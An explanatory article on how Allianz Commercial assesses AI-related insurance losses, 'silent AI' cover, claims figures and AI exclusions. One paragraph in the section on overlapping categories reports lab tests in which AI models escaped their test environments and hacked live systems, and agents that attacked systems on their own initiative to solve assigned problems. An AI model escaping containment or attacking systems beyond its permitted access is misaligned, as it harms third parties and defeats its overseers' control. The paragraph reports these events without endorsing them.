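# Allianz Commercial on AI liability, "silent AI" cover and EU regulation

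## Allianz Commercial and the insurance behind its AI analysis

Allianz Commercial is the part of the German insurance group Allianz that insures businesses, from family-owned firms to multinationals. Since 2018 it has published reports on who could sue its customers when an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, and which of their insurance policies would cover the claims. The latest, *Artificial intelligence: loss scenarios and claims developments*, came out on 19 November 2026. An insurer's view matters in practice because a company that cannot insure some use of AI must either bear any losses itself or give up that use.

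### The company and its angle on AI

Allianz has used the trading name Allianz Commercial since July 2023, when Allianz Global Corporate & Specialty (AGCS), which insured large corporations and specialist risks, joined with the commercial insurance businesses of Allianz's national companies, which serve mid-sized firms (Allianz Commercial, 2023). Each customer's contract is still with a separate legal carrier, such as Allianz Versicherungs-AG or Allianz France, and these carriers kept their own names and financial strength ratings. Customers include consumer brands, banks, shipping and aviation fleets, offshore wind parks and film productions. The combined business took in more than €19 billion in gross premium in 2022 and about €17.3 billion in 2025.

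An insurer has promised to pay for future losses, so it has to estimate how often AI will cause them, how large they will be, who will be legally liable and which policy will cover them. A developer is more concerned with how often a model errs and how to reduce those errors, and a regulator with whether a company has met its duties. Many AI errors never lead to claims because nobody notices or nobody sues. A model that works exactly as built can still lead to a claim if executives overstated its abilities to investors. Insurers also have particular reason to fear many losses at once. A single fault in a widely used model could bring an insurer several hundred claims in the same year if it covers that many of the affected companies.

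This position also limits what an insurer can see, because its files hold the losses that policyholders report. They mostly exclude harm to people with no legal remedy, losses at uninsured firms and losses below the policyholder's deductible.

By 2026 the company had a dedicated unit, the AI Risk and Claims Center of Excellence, headed by Michael Daum. He was running cyber claims worldwide when the company's annual survey, the *Allianz Risk Barometer* (2025), quoted him at the start of 2025. According to the November report, as described by Hinton (2026) in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, most insurers cannot yet identify AI-driven claims in their own records. Allianz is therefore building a framework to track such claims by cause of loss across all lines of business. Its four categories range from errors by an AI system itself to losses made worse by dependence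 on AI.

### What the policies pay for

Business insurance has two broad types. First-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as a burnt warehouse or the income a factory loses while it stands idle. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes others for harm it has caused, and usually the legal costs of contesting their claims.

One event can cause both first-party losses and liability claims. Allianz Commercial's *Allianz ranks top emerging liability trends for professional services firms* (2023) traces how costs spread after a law firm is hacked. The firm first pays to deal with the breach and the disruption, which is a first-party loss. Data protection authorities may then investigate and fine it. People whose data leaked may sue, sometimes in large groups, and clients may claim for leaked information or interrupted business. If the firm's reputation suffers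 and its shares fall, investors may sue too.

Five kinds of policy recur in the company's writing on AI.

Product liability insurance covers a company's liability when its product injures someone or damages property. It generally does not pay to replace or recall the faulty product. Allianz Commercial's *Trebling of “nuclear” court verdicts challenges companies and liability insurers* (2024) attributes more than 40% of the value of liability claims over five years to defective products, the largest share of any cause. The same release describes how one harmful ingredient in a medicine can lead to lawsuits against many producers, and so to claims from many policyholders. Insurers have long experience of this accumulation risk in the pharmaceutical industry.

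Professional indemnity insurance, called errors and omissions cover in the US, protects lawyers, accountants, engineers, architects and other advisers when their mistakes cost clients money. Allianz Commercial gave the early AI example of a New York lawyer whose ChatGPT-aided brief cited six non-existent court decisions. In such a case, the insurance is mainly meant to cover any loss to the client, rather than the court's sanction.

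Directors' and officers' insurance covers claims made against company leaders personally. It often also covers the company when shareholders sue over its public statements. AI has become a source of such claims partly through AI washing, in which a firm overstates its AI capabilities. Allianz Commercial's *Key risk trends for Directors and Officers in 2025* warned that these exaggerations could lead to securities class actions, and that any foreign company listed on a US exchange faces the same risk.

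Cyber insurance typically covers both the policyholder's own costs, such as restoring systems and replacing lost income, and its liability for leaked data. Ransomware, software that locks a victim's systems until the victim pays, made up 60% of the value of cyber claims above €1 million in the first half of 2025, according to Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* (2025).

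Crime insurance is first-party cover for theft of money or property by employees or outsiders. Many policies also cover losses when an impostor persuades an employee to transfer funds, often up to a lower limit. A convincing fake voice or video makes this kind of fraud easier.

Whether any of these policies pays depends on its insuring clause, definitions and exclusions. The insuring clause sets out what the insurer promises to cover, such as claims that clients make during the policy year over the firm's professional services. Definitions set out what counts as a claim or a professional service. Exclusions remove particular losses from the cover, and some contain exceptions that restore part of it. A directors' and officers' policy commonly excludes fraud, but only once a court has finally established it, so the policy can still pay for accused executives' defence until then. In English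 and American law, the policyholder generally has to show that a loss falls within the insuring clause, and the insurer has to show that an exclusion applies.

Suppose an engineering firm relies on an AI tool that miscalculates a load, and the client has to rebuild a floor. The client's claim falls within the insuring clause because it concerns professional services, and the clause is based on the engineer's duty rather than the tool used. Unless an exclusion applies, the insurer pays up to the policy's limit, minus the firm's own share, even if neither side considered AI when they signed. Insurers call this possible but unstated cover "silent AI".

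### The publications, 2018 to 2026

AGCS published *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence* in March 2018. As summarised by Allianz (2018), the report grouped its concerns under software accessibility, safety, accountability, liability and ethics, and argued that existing law might leave nobody liable for some decisions AI systems make. With no AI claims to analyse, it relied on expert opinion and estimates, many from other sources, such as a Lloyd's of London figure of more than $50 billion for a major global cyber-attack. Its observation that the same programming error could recur across many machines has aged well.

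*Professional Indemnity Insurance Claims*, which Allianz Commercial published in July 2023, draws on over 93,000 claims, worth €2.2 billion, that AGCS had handled over more than 20 years. Its assessment of AI comes from the company's specialists rather than from a count of those claims. They graded emerging trends by likelihood, timing, expected size and ease of mitigation, and gave the use of new technologies, including AI tools, the lowest of four grades, "minor impact".

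Allianz Commercial's *Five liability loss trends to watch*, published in November 2024, combines the views of claims experts with outside figures on American jury awards. AI is the last of the five trends, under the label "robo law", and the section mostly covers its use as a tool for litigation. In an example picked out by Insurance Journal (2024), claimants' lawyers could use AI to search scientific and regulatory papers for a chemical newly classified as carcinogenic. That would increase the number of lawsuits against companies whether or not they used AI themselves, which is a different problem from an AI system causing harm.

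Allianz Commercial's *Generative AI and evolving threats* (February 2025) is mainly about cyber-attacks and defences. It relies on the judgement of the company's cyber consultants and on market projections. The January 2026 Risk Barometer is an opinion survey.

Allianz's AI analysis first focused on claims in July 2026, with *AI Risk*, a short article built around Daum's assessment. *AI Risk* conceded that few AI losses had been confirmed, but argued that AI probably played a part in many incidents where nobody could prove it. Daum sees the claims, so this is an informed view, but it remains opinion because losses in which AI cannot be identified are missing from any count of AI losses.

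The November report combines all these kinds of evidence. LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), a reprint of the press release, refers to AI-related claims worth millions of euros that the company is tracking, and cites outside counts of incidents and lawsuits. Hinton reports on a new survey by Allianz and The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' and officers' liability, in which 86% of 250 professionals in 25 countries expected AI-related claims to have a major impact on that line of insurance.

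The press release contains no total number or value of AI claims, although Allianz Commercial can supply such totals where it has them. Its October 2026 study of business interruption, listed in the company's *News and insights*, covers almost 8,000 claims over five years, worth almost €7 billion. Other insurers also lack AI data. In mid-2025, the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for insurers at Lloyd's of London, surveyed its members' opinions on AI losses because the market had no underwriting or claims data.

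### The Risk Barometer

Both the July article and the November press release rely on one survey result, AI's rise from tenth to second place among business risks. Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer* (2026) reports that the company surveyed 3,338 people in 97 countries and territories in October and November 2025. They were Allianz customers, brokers and members of industry trade organisations, along with risk consultants, underwriters, managers and claims experts, some of them from Allianz. The ranking therefore partly reflects the insurer's own concern. Large companies, with annual revenue above $500 million, accounted for 44% of the answers.

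Each respondent chose an industry they knew well and named up to three risks as the most important. AI appeared in 32% of responses, up from 10% a year earlier. Cyber incidents appeared in 42% and business interruption in 29%.

In the 2025 edition of its Risk Barometer, Allianz Commercial included AI under "New technologies", with the risk impact of AI and connected or autonomous machines as examples. In 2026 it renamed the category "Artificial intelligence" and gave implementation challenges, liability exposures and misinformation as examples. The narrower label by itself should have lowered the score. But it also names a widely discussed risk, and it invites votes from people worried about misinformation or lawsuits, who might previously have chosen another category. The 2026 report mentions the new name in its notes on method, but the company's web chapter, *Allianz Risk Barometer 2026*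 (2026), lists AI's rankings back to 2021 as one continuous series.

A rise of 22 percentage points is too large to attribute to a label with any confidence. Concern about AI very probably did grow, though it is harder to say by how much. As a rough check, both editions of the survey also asked whether AI was bringing respondents' industries more benefits or more risks. The share who saw more benefits fell from 50% to 44%, while the share who saw more risks rose from 15% to 19%. These changes are in the same direction but much smaller. The two questions measure different things, however, since a person can think AI is beneficial on balance and still rank it among the top three risks.

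The Barometer measures concern about risks, not losses from them, so its ranking is not a forecast of claims. Product recalls and serial defects came eighteenth in 2026, with 4% of responses, although defective products had been the costliest cause of liability claims in the company's own analysis two years earlier. The comparison is loose, because the Barometer covers every kind of business risk and the analysis covers only liability. AI shows the opposite pattern. It ranked second in the survey but is outside the top 20 causes of loss on current claims data, according to the November press release.

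### Allianz's commercial interest

Allianz Commercial sells the types of insurance it writes about. Its website lists cyber, liability and financial lines, a category that includes directors' and officers' and professional indemnity insurance. The July article advises companies to decide which AI risks to reduce, accept or transfer, and transferring a risk usually means insuring it. The February 2025 report forecast that the cyber insurance market would roughly double to nearly $30 billion, with AI playing a major role, and predicted new policies covering liability for AI errors. An insurer that persuades customers that their existing policies hide large losses could also find it easier to charge more for those policies or exclude AI from them.

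Allianz Commercial also has an incentive to judge AI risk accurately, because an insurer that misjudges a risk pays for the mistake in claims. Several of its statements do not help it sell insurance, including its "minor" grade of 2023 and its admission that confirmed losses remain few. These statements deserve more trust than its predictions of a coming wave of losses, which no claims data yet support.

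Allianz also uses AI in its own underwriting. According to Allianz, its generative AI tool BRIAN answers underwriters' questions from the company's underwriting guides and links to the relevant passage. The company is exploring AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, to collect and process information for underwriting.

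## What counts as an AI loss, and what the claims show

To count AI losses, an insurer first has to decide how large a part AI must play in a loss. Allianz Commercial set a low threshold in its November 2026 report. Its four categories include losses that an AI system causes, but also losses in which the AI worked as intended, belonged to a criminal or had stopped running. The broad definition helps an insurer find every way AI might lead to a claim, but a total for "AI losses" would be a poor measure of how often AI systems go wrong.

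### The four categories

In a direct AI loss, an AI system is the primary cause of harm through a wrong action, decision, recommendation or output. Hinton describes an example from the report, a truck crash whose victim claimed that a driver-assistance system had failed to detect a vehicle in its blind spot. The case fits the definition imperfectly because, on the victim's account, the system failed to prevent a collision that the driver also failed to prevent. A court might therefore divide the blame between the driver, the haulage company and the manufacturer. It may also be unclear whether such a system is AI, since some blind-spot monitors use radar and fixed rules while others use trained image recognition.

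A count of these crashes also leaves out the ones the technology prevented. At its 13th Motor Day, Allianz reported that driver-assistance systems had significantly reduced the frequency of motor liability claims. An insurer could therefore record more direct AI losses on the road each year while paying for fewer accidents overall.

In an AI-related loss, AI is a material factor, but the loss arises from a wider business, governance, legal, reputational or third-party problem. AI washing is the main example. Typically, a company listed in the US tells investors that its AI does something valuable, and its share price falls when they learn that it doesn't. People who bought shares at the inflated price bring a securities class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of all such buyers. They generally have to show that the statements were misleading and that executives knew this or were reckless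 about it.

LiveNews.co.nz also mentions lawsuits over a company's failure to foresee and disclose the damage AI could do to its business. A publisher might face one if it told investors that subscriptions were secure while chatbots were already drawing its readers away. Neither these lawsuits nor those over AI washing require an AI system to malfunction, and in an extreme case of AI washing, the company has no AI at all.

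An AI-accelerated loss is one in which AI enables, scales up or speeds up malicious activity. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost £20 million after a deepfake video call tricked an employee in Hong Kong. AI's role is unusually clear here because the fake video was the means of deception. A phishing email rarely contains such clear evidence that a chatbot wrote it. Criminals were impersonating executives by email and telephone long before deepfakes existed, so some of these frauds would have succeeded without AI. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, treats deepfakes and cheaper automated attacks as an expansion of existing cyber risk. Cover for them generally remains in cyber and crime policies.

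In an AI-dependency loss, something other than AI causes the initial event, but reliance on AI and the lack of a fallback make the loss longer or more expensive. Allianz Commercial handled a claim from a large retailer that used AI for forecasting, inventory and warehouse operations. A cyber-related outage at an IT supplier disabled the platform these tools ran on. The distribution centres switched to paper, and staff picked the wrong products, lost track of stock and fell behind on deliveries. Michael Daum believes dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did.

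That judgement is hard to check, because a retailer with conventional warehouse software would also have had to switch to paper. Suppose, with invented figures, that the outage cost €10 million, but would have cost €7 million with conventional software and €2 million with a well-rehearsed manual fallback. The lack of a fallback then accounts for €8 million of the loss, but the use of AI instead of conventional software accounts for only €3 million. The same doubt applies to another of the report's cases, in which a cyberattack left a large company's staff processing millions of dollars in transactions with pen and paper. Of the four categories, this is the one where losses from computerisation in general are most likely to be attributed to AI.

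### Where the categories overlap

A claim over a facial recognition tool that breaches privacy could be classed as an AI claim, a privacy claim or both. Allianz Commercial (2025) listed privacy litigation, including lawsuits over wrongful data collection, among the main sources of loss in its annual study of cyber claims. Its cyber figures may therefore already include some claims of this kind.

The tool could also fall into more than one of the four AI categories. If it wrongly identifies someone as a shoplifter, the harm comes from an incorrect output, so the loss is a direct AI loss. If it identifies everyone correctly but the shop had no right to scan their faces, the failure is in governance and the loss is AI-related. One lawsuit could easily include both complaints.

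Attacks by AI agents are a newer kind of loss that is hard to classify. The November report mentions laboratory tests in which AI models escaped their test environments and hacked into live systems. According to *Folgeschäden des Fortschritts*, the German newspaper Ostfriesen-Zeitung's version of a news agency report, the AI developer Anthropic acknowledged in August that its agents had carried out attacks on their own initiative to solve problems set by developers. The victim of such an attack would report it to its cyber insurer as an ordinary hack. Under Allianz Commercial's definitions, it looks more like a direct AI loss because no criminal was using the AI, but the insurer would know this only if somebody traced the attack to its source.

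Other organisations divide AI losses differently. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, a guide from a rival insurer, lists six mechanisms by which AI changes losses across cyber, crime, liability and governance. One of them is also called "dependency", but Chubb uses the word for the risk from a chain of outside suppliers. Until insurers agree on definitions, nobody can safely add their figures together or compare them.

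### What the figures count

The total cost of AI losses is unknown. *KI beschäftigt Versicherer mit Forderungen in Millionenhöhe* (2026), an article in the Swiss IT magazine Netzwoche, reports that the millions of euros in AI claims Allianz Commercial is tracking are reserves, the money an insurer sets aside for what it expects claims to cost. The final payments could be higher or lower.

Accounts of the report's largest figure, US$100 million, differ. According to the press release, cases such as the vehicle accidents and the shareholder lawsuits could easily lead to "total insurance industry losses" of about that amount, which sounds like a sum for all of them. Hinton and Netzwoche both give it as the possible cost of a single case. They are more likely to be right, because both articles include details from the report that the press release omits, including the retailer's outage. "Total"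 also makes sense for one case, because several insurers often share the cover for a large company and each would pay part of the loss.

A total of $100 million for all known cases would be minor for an industry in which Allianz Commercial alone takes in more than €17 billion a year. But if a single case could cost that much, ten could cost $1 billion. Either way, the figure describes a possible loss, and Netzwoche says no insurer has confirmed one of that size.

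Allianz Commercial relies mainly on outside counts for evidence of growth. The AI Risk Initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recorded 179 AI incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. The press release correctly describes this as a rise of more than 150% in two years, though annual growth slowed from 72% to 48%. These counts don't measure insured losses, because they can include incidents that cost no company any money and miss expensive claims that companies settle. The number recorded also depends on how closely journalists and researchers look for incidents.

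The lawsuit figures relate more directly to insurance claims, because a company facing a securities class action usually notifies its directors' and officers' insurer. Investors filed seven AI-related class actions in the US in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 22 in the first eight months of 2026. At that rate 2026 would end with about 33, roughly twice the 2025 total. However, the counts up to 2025 come from the consultancy Cornerstone Research, and the 2026 count comes from the blog The D&O Diary. If the blog defines "AI-related" more broadly, part of the increase comes from the change of source. The number of filings is also a poor guide to eventual cost, since courts dismiss many securities class actions and the rest often take years to settle.

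Artists and media companies had filed 115 intellectual property lawsuits against AI developers by mid-2026. These cases matter greatly to the developers and their insurers, but much less to a manufacturer or a bank that only uses AI.

In the survey by Allianz and The D&O Diary, 92% of the 250 professionals believed that poor AI governance makes claims against directors and officers more likely. AI washing and data privacy tied as the top risk, each ranked first by 28% of respondents, followed by intellectual property disputes at 20%. The answers show what specialists are preparing for. The agreement about governance is not surprising, because poor governance of almost anything makes claims more likely.

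### The "tip of the iceberg" argument

Daum describes confirmed AI losses as "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". Allianz Commercial argues that businesses' true exposure is larger than the confirmed claims suggest because companies use AI widely, AI systems inevitably make some errors, insurers file the resulting claims under older labels, and losses lag behind adoption.

Companies use AI widely, and much of this use is undocumented because employees use public chatbots or AI features in ordinary software without asking for approval. A company may therefore not know that AI contributed to a mistake, and its insurer is even less likely to know.

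The premise about errors rests on how these systems work. A language model produces likely text and can produce a false statement that sounds as confident as a true one. In its July 2026 article, Allianz added that AI systems are sensitive to small changes in input and that even well-designed ones will inevitably make errors. At scale, a low error rate still produces many errors. For example, a hypothetical lender whose AI system makes a million decisions a year and gets 0.1% wrong would make 1,000 errors a year.

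This calculation does not show that the lender's exposure has grown. If its staff used to get 0.5% of the same decisions wrong, they made 5,000 errors a year, and the AI system has cut that by four-fifths. Many errors never become claims. If one error in 50 leads to a claim of €10,000, the lender faces 20 claims totalling €200,000, and its deductible might absorb most of that.

The stronger reason for concern is that AI errors can share a cause. While twenty employees tend to make different mistakes, one model may wrongly refuse the same kind of applicant every time. Those applicants may then have grounds to sue together, and a court would be considering a pattern of errors.

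Insurers also file AI losses under older labels, since they have long organised claims by type of policy. Correcting the labels would not add to what insurers pay, because a deepfake fraud costs a crime insurer the same amount whether it is recorded as "fraud" or "AI". These losses are missing from the count of AI claims, but they are already in insurers' accounts and, to some extent, reflected in premiums. Better labels would mainly help an insurer see which customers are riskier and which losses are likely to grow.

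Only the lag concerns losses that insurers have not yet had to pay. Lags are familiar in liability insurance because people may take years to discover a harm, identify who was responsible and sue. Asbestos claims, the best-known example, arrived decades after workers had breathed in the fibres. A lag can explain why there are few claims today, but it can't be used to predict how many will follow.

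Low counts, such as AI's absence from the top 20 causes of loss, could also mean that AI losses really are low. Cyber insurance offers a partial test, because AI-assisted attacks should raise cyber losses whatever label the insurer uses. The November report cites an 89% rise in attacks by adversaries using AI, reported by the security company CrowdStrike, and an FBI estimate that AI-related cybercrime cost Americans $893 million in 2025. Yet Allianz Commercial received around 300 cyber claims in the first half of 2025, about as many as a year earlier. The overall severity of claims fell by more than half, and the number of claims above €1 million fell by around 30%.

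In African Eye Report's *Allianz Commercial* (2025), a reprint of the company's press release on these figures, Daum credits policyholders with stopping some attacks earlier. AI may still have increased losses, but any extra cost was too small to outweigh the improvement in defences over the period the figures cover. That period ends in mid-2025, so the figures don't reflect the much more capable AI systems of 2026.

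AI washing is one of the most visible sources of claims, but it doesn't support the premise about errors. Shareholders sue because executives misdescribed the company, and they could do the same over exaggerated claims about a new drug or an oil field. A rise in these lawsuits is good evidence that directors' and officers' insurers will pay more, but not that many AI systems are malfunctioning undetected.

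According to the November press release, an "AI-enhanced" ransomware attack that progresses to data theft and encryption can cost 1,000 times as much as one that the victim detects and contains early. In September 2025 Daum gave the same multiple, in almost the same words, for ransomware attacks in general. Allianz Commercial might have repeated the analysis for AI-enhanced attacks and found the same ratio, but it seems more likely that somebody added "AI-enhanced" to the earlier claim, especially as Allianz had acknowledged in July that it cannot always verify the use of AI in attacks. In either case the ratio compares late detection with early detection, so it shows the value of catching an intruder quickly, not how much AI adds to the damage.

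### One fault, many claims

The case for concern about accumulation risk is stronger. Companies in almost every industry are adopting AI at the same time, and many of their systems rely on the same language models, training data, cloud services and data centres. Michael Bruch, who leads Allianz Commercial's risk consulting advisory services worldwide, warns that "an issue with one model could become a worldwide issue".

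A simplified example with invented figures shows why this worries insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance every year of an AI loss of €1 million. The insurer expects an average of ten losses a year, or €10 million. If the losses are independent, a year with more than 20 is very unlikely. Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use the same model, and that there is a 1% chance each year of a fault that costs each of them €1 million. The average is still €10 million a year, but most years have no losses and about one year in 100 has losses of €1 billion.

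In the second situation, the insurer has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, so it would learn very little about the danger from a decade with none. This answers the objection about low claims better than the argument from hidden losses does, because it holds even if insurers have identified every AI loss so far.

Real companies are less alike than those in the example. They use different versions of a model for different tasks, and some check its output before acting on it. A developer can also correct a fault for all its customers at once, but only after noticing it. An outage is obvious within minutes, but slightly wrong answers could affect thousands of companies for months before anyone notices.

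Using several suppliers may offer only limited protection, because a study reported by Herrmann (2026) in *Nach Allianz* found similar weaknesses in different AI systems. CyberCube treats dependence on a single point of failure as a source of accumulation, and Chubb expects AI to make losses more correlated. No published claims record yet shows how large these correlated losses might be.

### Tracking claims by cause

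Allianz Commercial plans to track AI claims by cause, so a claims handler could mark a payment under a crime policy as AI-accelerated and still count it in the crime figures. CyberCube took a similar approach in 2026, matching types of AI event to types of policy and leaving each insurer to work out the details.

For the results to be useful, handlers would need a consistent rule for cases that fit several categories and a way to record how much AI contributed to the loss. Otherwise the whole cost of the retailer's outage might appear as an AI loss. Handlers would also need policyholders to keep records of how they use AI, because they can't code information that a company doesn't have.

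The plan would also make a rise in AI claims harder to interpret. Once handlers start asking whether AI played a part, they will record more AI claims even if nothing else changes. Allianz Commercial could separate this effect from a real increase by applying the same rules to a sample of claims from earlier years.

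## When a policy says nothing about AI

Most business insurance policies do not mention AI, according to a survey by the broker Arthur J. Gallagher reported in Business Insurance's *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change* (2026). One in five of the insurance professionals surveyed said a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the past year, and insurance fully covered just over half of those losses. The others may not have been fully covered for ordinary reasons, such as a deductible or a low limit, so the survey does not show that missing AI wording was the cause.

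### Silent AI and hidden AI losses

"Silent AI" cover is the possibility that a policy covers losses caused by AI when its wording neither expressly includes nor excludes them. Because this depends on the policy wording, it can exist before any loss occurs. A hidden AI loss is one that an insurer has already recorded, but without noting in the claim file that AI contributed to it.

A loss can be both silent and hidden. If a crime policy with no AI wording pays for a deepfake fraud and the claims handler records it only as fraud, the cover was silent and the loss is hidden. If the handler notes the deepfake, the loss is no longer hidden, but the cover was still silent. A loss can also be hidden when the policy expressly deals with AI. For example, an insurer might pay a claim that its AI exclusion should have ruled out, because nobody told it that a chatbot had made the error. If a policy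 expressly covers AI errors and the insurer records the claim as one, the loss is neither silent nor hidden.

### The model: silent cyber

The term "silent AI" is modelled on "silent cyber". Older property and liability policies did not mention cyber-attacks, so policyholders could claim under them when an attack shut down their business. After the NotPetya malware attack of June 2017, the drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers refused to pay, citing the policies' exclusion for acts of war. New Jersey courts ruled that the exclusion did not apply, and the remaining insurers settled in early 2024.

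In 2017 Britain's insurance regulator told insurers to manage their exposure to cyber losses that their policies neither clearly covered nor excluded. In 2019 Lloyd's of London announced that its insurers would have to make clear in every policy whether it covered cyber losses, starting with property policies in January 2020. Many insurers excluded most cyber losses from traditional policies and sold separate cyber insurance instead. Allianz had announced in 2018 that its traditional policies would generally cover injury and physical damage from a cyber event, while purely financial losses would need a cyber policy.

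It is harder to write a policy exclusion for AI than for cyber-attacks. A cyber-attack is usually a distinct event with an intruder and a time of entry, so an insurer can define what is excluded. But companies use AI in ordinary work, where a chatbot's wrong figure looks the same as an analyst's.

A policy that doesn't mention AI may still exclude an AI loss through a cyber clause. Some of these clauses exclude losses from any error in operating a computer system. If an AI controller ruins a batch of chemicals, for example, a property insurer could rely on such a clause to deny the claim.

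### What Allianz Commercial says about cover

Allianz Commercial does not appear to have adopted the phrase "silent AI". The press release for the November 2026 report, as reprinted by LiveNews.co.nz, refers instead to "hidden exposure", by which Michael Daum means incidents that "go under the radar". The phrase is also absent from the July 2026 article and from the company's web summary of its February 2025 report. Brokers, insurance lawyers and other insurers do use it. In the trade press, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that silent wording could leave claims in dispute under cyber, professional indemnity and other liability policies.

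Allianz has written about the underlying problem since 2018, when it predicted that responsibility would shift from people to machines and their manufacturers, and that insurers would have to adapt traditional policies. By February 2025, Allianz Commercial also expected cyber policies to cover deepfake attacks and AI-assisted deception explicitly, which would amount to affirmative cover. It also foresaw short-term cover priced by use, alongside the new policies for AI errors.

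Whether insurers adapt an existing policy or create a new one for AI can matter to the customer. An engineer whose professional indemnity policy expressly includes AI-assisted work needs only that policy. If insurers move AI errors into a separate product, the engineer has to buy both, and may face two insurers who each argue that the other should pay.

The 2026 advice is mostly about how companies should behave. Allianz Commercial's chief executive, Thomas Lillelund, says they should decide which risks to reduce, accept or transfer, and should have clear accountability, human oversight and workable fallbacks. These measures could prevent losses, but a company that adopts them all still won't know whether its policies cover an AI error. Neither the July article nor the November press release announces an AI exclusion in Allianz's own policies or promises that silent policies will pay.

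### A €2 million hallucination

Suppose a consultancy advises a retailer on whether to open shops abroad. A consultant asks a chatbot for the size of the market and copies the answer into the report without checking it. The figure is a hallucination. The retailer relies on the figure, opens the shops and loses €2 million. The consultancy has a professional indemnity policy with a €5 million limit and a €100,000 deductible, as well as general liability, cyber and directors' and officers' policies.

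Allianz Commercial anticipated this kind of claim in July 2023 and named management consultants among the exposed professions. Diego Assef, who led its professional indemnity claims practice, warned that using generative AI without training could bring sanctions and civil claims "against all types of professionals". He also warned that an error could be repeated across high-volume work.

The client would normally have to show that the consultancy failed to take reasonable care. That failure lies in not checking the figure, since a hallucination doesn't prove carelessness by itself. Kohane and Williams (2026) remind American insurance lawyers that a language model can't tell whether its answers are true. A consultant who ought to know this would struggle to defend copying a number unchecked. David Ackerman, head of financial lines claims at Allianz Commercial, drew the same lesson in November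 2026. Hinton describes court sanctions against law firms for AI-generated citations, then quotes Ackerman's warning that nobody should take AI output "as gospel".

The likely results under typical wordings are as follows.

| Policy | Silent on AI | With a broad AI exclusion | With affirmative AI cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional indemnity | Pays €1.9 million, plus defence costs | Pays nothing | Pays, if the error meets the policy's conditions |
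| General liability | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays nothing, unless the cover extends to purely financial loss |
| Cyber | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays only if the cover includes errors without a cyber incident |
| Directors' and officers' | Does not pay the client's loss, but may defend directors if someone sues them | Pays nothing, even for the directors' defence | Covers claims against directors, but not the client's loss |

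Only the professional indemnity policy is designed for this loss. If it doesn't mention AI, it should pay for the same reason as the engineering firm's policy in the earlier example. The consultancy and its insurer could still disagree over what the consultancy disclosed when it bought the policy. In England, an insurer can reduce its payment, and sometimes refuse to pay, if the firm failed to disclose something that would have affected the policy's terms.

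Professional indemnity policies also commonly exclude refunds of the firm's own fees. In 2025 Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee for a government report that contained invented references. A consultancy in that position may have no insurance claim, because it has lost income and the client has suffered no further damage.

An AI exclusion could remove the whole €1.9 million. The American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion in 2025 that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. Under wording that broad, arguing that the real mistake was human would not help the consultancy. A narrower exclusion, such as one for AI products that the firm sells, would leave this claim covered.

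To rely on the exclusion, the insurer would have to show that the figure came from an AI system. A consultancy that saved its chat logs would provide that proof, and could lose a claim that might have been paid if it had kept no records. Broad exclusions could therefore discourage the record-keeping that Allianz Commercial needs to track AI claims.

Affirmative cover might be a sentence in the existing policy confirming that professional services include work done with AI, or it might be a separate policy. According to Carrier Management (2026), separate policies typically cover liability from model error even when no cyber event has occurred. In one approach, the insurer assesses each model individually, considering the industry, use, version and any underlying foundation model, and defines what counts as a failure.

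That precision helps with pricing, but it can make affirmative cover narrower than the cover under a policy that doesn't mention AI. If an affirmative policy pays only when a model's error rate rises above an agreed level, it would not cover one invented figure from a model that otherwise performs normally. The consultancy could also lose its cover by switching to a newer model halfway through the year.

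The other policies do not cover the client's loss, for reasons unrelated to AI. General liability insurance mainly covers injury to people and damage to their property, and the retailer suffered neither. The standard American form also covers some other harms, including defamation, so it could apply if the chatbot had invented a fraud allegation against a competitor. Cyber insurance usually requires a security breach, a data leak or a system failure, but here the chatbot ran normally. Directors' and officers' policies commonly exclude claims over professional services, but such a policy might apply if shareholders later sued the consultancy's directors for misleading them about its controls on AI.

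Chubb warns that a single AI event can trigger several policies at once. The consultancy's professional indemnity policy might then cover the client's claim while an AI exclusion in another policy removes cover for the shareholders' claim, or the reverse.

### How common such claims are

Most of the evidence on hallucinations in professional work comes from lawyers, because the invented citations they file end up in public court records. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), listed 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases by October 2026. These cases did not necessarily lead to insurance claims, since a judge may catch a false citation before it costs the client anything.

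In a survey by the American broker EPIC, underwriters of lawyers' professional indemnity insurance reported rising losses as the profession adopts AI (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*). Even a modest increase would matter to Allianz Commercial, because lawyers accounted for 30% of its professional indemnity losses of €1 million or more in an analysis it published in 2023, followed by construction professionals with 27%.

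### The market's response

Lerner (2026) reports in *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* that the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wordings for American insurers, issued AI exclusions for general liability policies in 2025. Insurers have been able to add them since January 2026 but don't have to. The exclusions apply to generative AI, meaning systems that create content such as text, images or code. The widest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation arising out of generative AI, while a narrower version removes cover only for harms such as defamation.

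The ISO exclusions would make no difference to the consultancy, because general liability insurance did not cover its client's loss anyway. They could matter a great deal to a manufacturer whose customer is injured after following instructions that a chatbot wrote, because without the exclusion that would be an ordinary injury claim.

In April 2026, Lerner wrote that insurers had only begun rewriting policies and that the first affirmative cover was just appearing. By November, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional indemnity policies, and that most clients had not checked their policies. Rosanes found a divided market with no clear standard.

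Insurers have little data for these decisions, so the Lloyd's Market Association had to ask its members for their opinions in mid-2025. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026) lists loss scenarios that involve many kinds of policy. In one, an AI inspection system misses critical defects and the manufacturer has to recall its products. In another, an AI-driven safety system at a power station fails and people are hurt. Recall and liability policies already deal with events like these when the cause is a human or a conventional machine.

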